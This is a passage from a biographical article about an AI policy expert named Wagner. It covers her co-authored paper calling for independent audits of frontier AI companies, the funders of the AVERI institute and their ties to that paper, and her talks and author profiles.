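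Wagner's co-authors included Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who had been on the other side from her in the 2024 Carnegie debate about SB 1047, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. Others came from research groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research.

Some of AVERI's funders also had connections to the paper. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors included Fathom, whose employee Bri Treece co-wrote the paper, and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist AI insurer with two people on the author list. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies also donated. The paper recommends that governments require frontier AI companies to have explicit insurance for AI risks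 when they sell to the public sector, which could bring specialist AI insurers more business. Kahn does not mention Wagner, and she is not known to have held a post at AVERI.

The subject was close to her earlier work on the startup commitments, which also relied on testing and investor pressure. Brundage told Kahn that investors might now demand audits of the largest AI companies too, to avoid taking on unknown risks. He expected similar pressure from insurers and businesses that buy AI.

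### Talks and other appearances

Wagner also spoke at Vision Weekend Puerto Rico 2026, an event run by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technologies. The institute published a recording of her talk, "How to Build Trustworthy AI". In its profile, it describes her as a computational social scientist who became a startup operator, investor and policy expert. Computational social scientists use large data sets and computer methods to study people's behavior, which fits her Oxford degree and her work on research data at Meta.

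Foresight lists her interests as AI governance, trust and safety, and reducing regulatory barriers to useful new technologies. She worked on the first two before 2025. The third is close to the Abundance Institute's mission and does not appear in the Berggruen Institute's description of her 2022–2023 fellowship.

Just Security, an online publication on law and security, lists Wagner as a guest author. The only item under her name appears to be an undated podcast episode. Lawfare also has a contributor profile for her, but her only known dated work for it is the July 2025 podcast.

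No later change of post was known by early December 2026.
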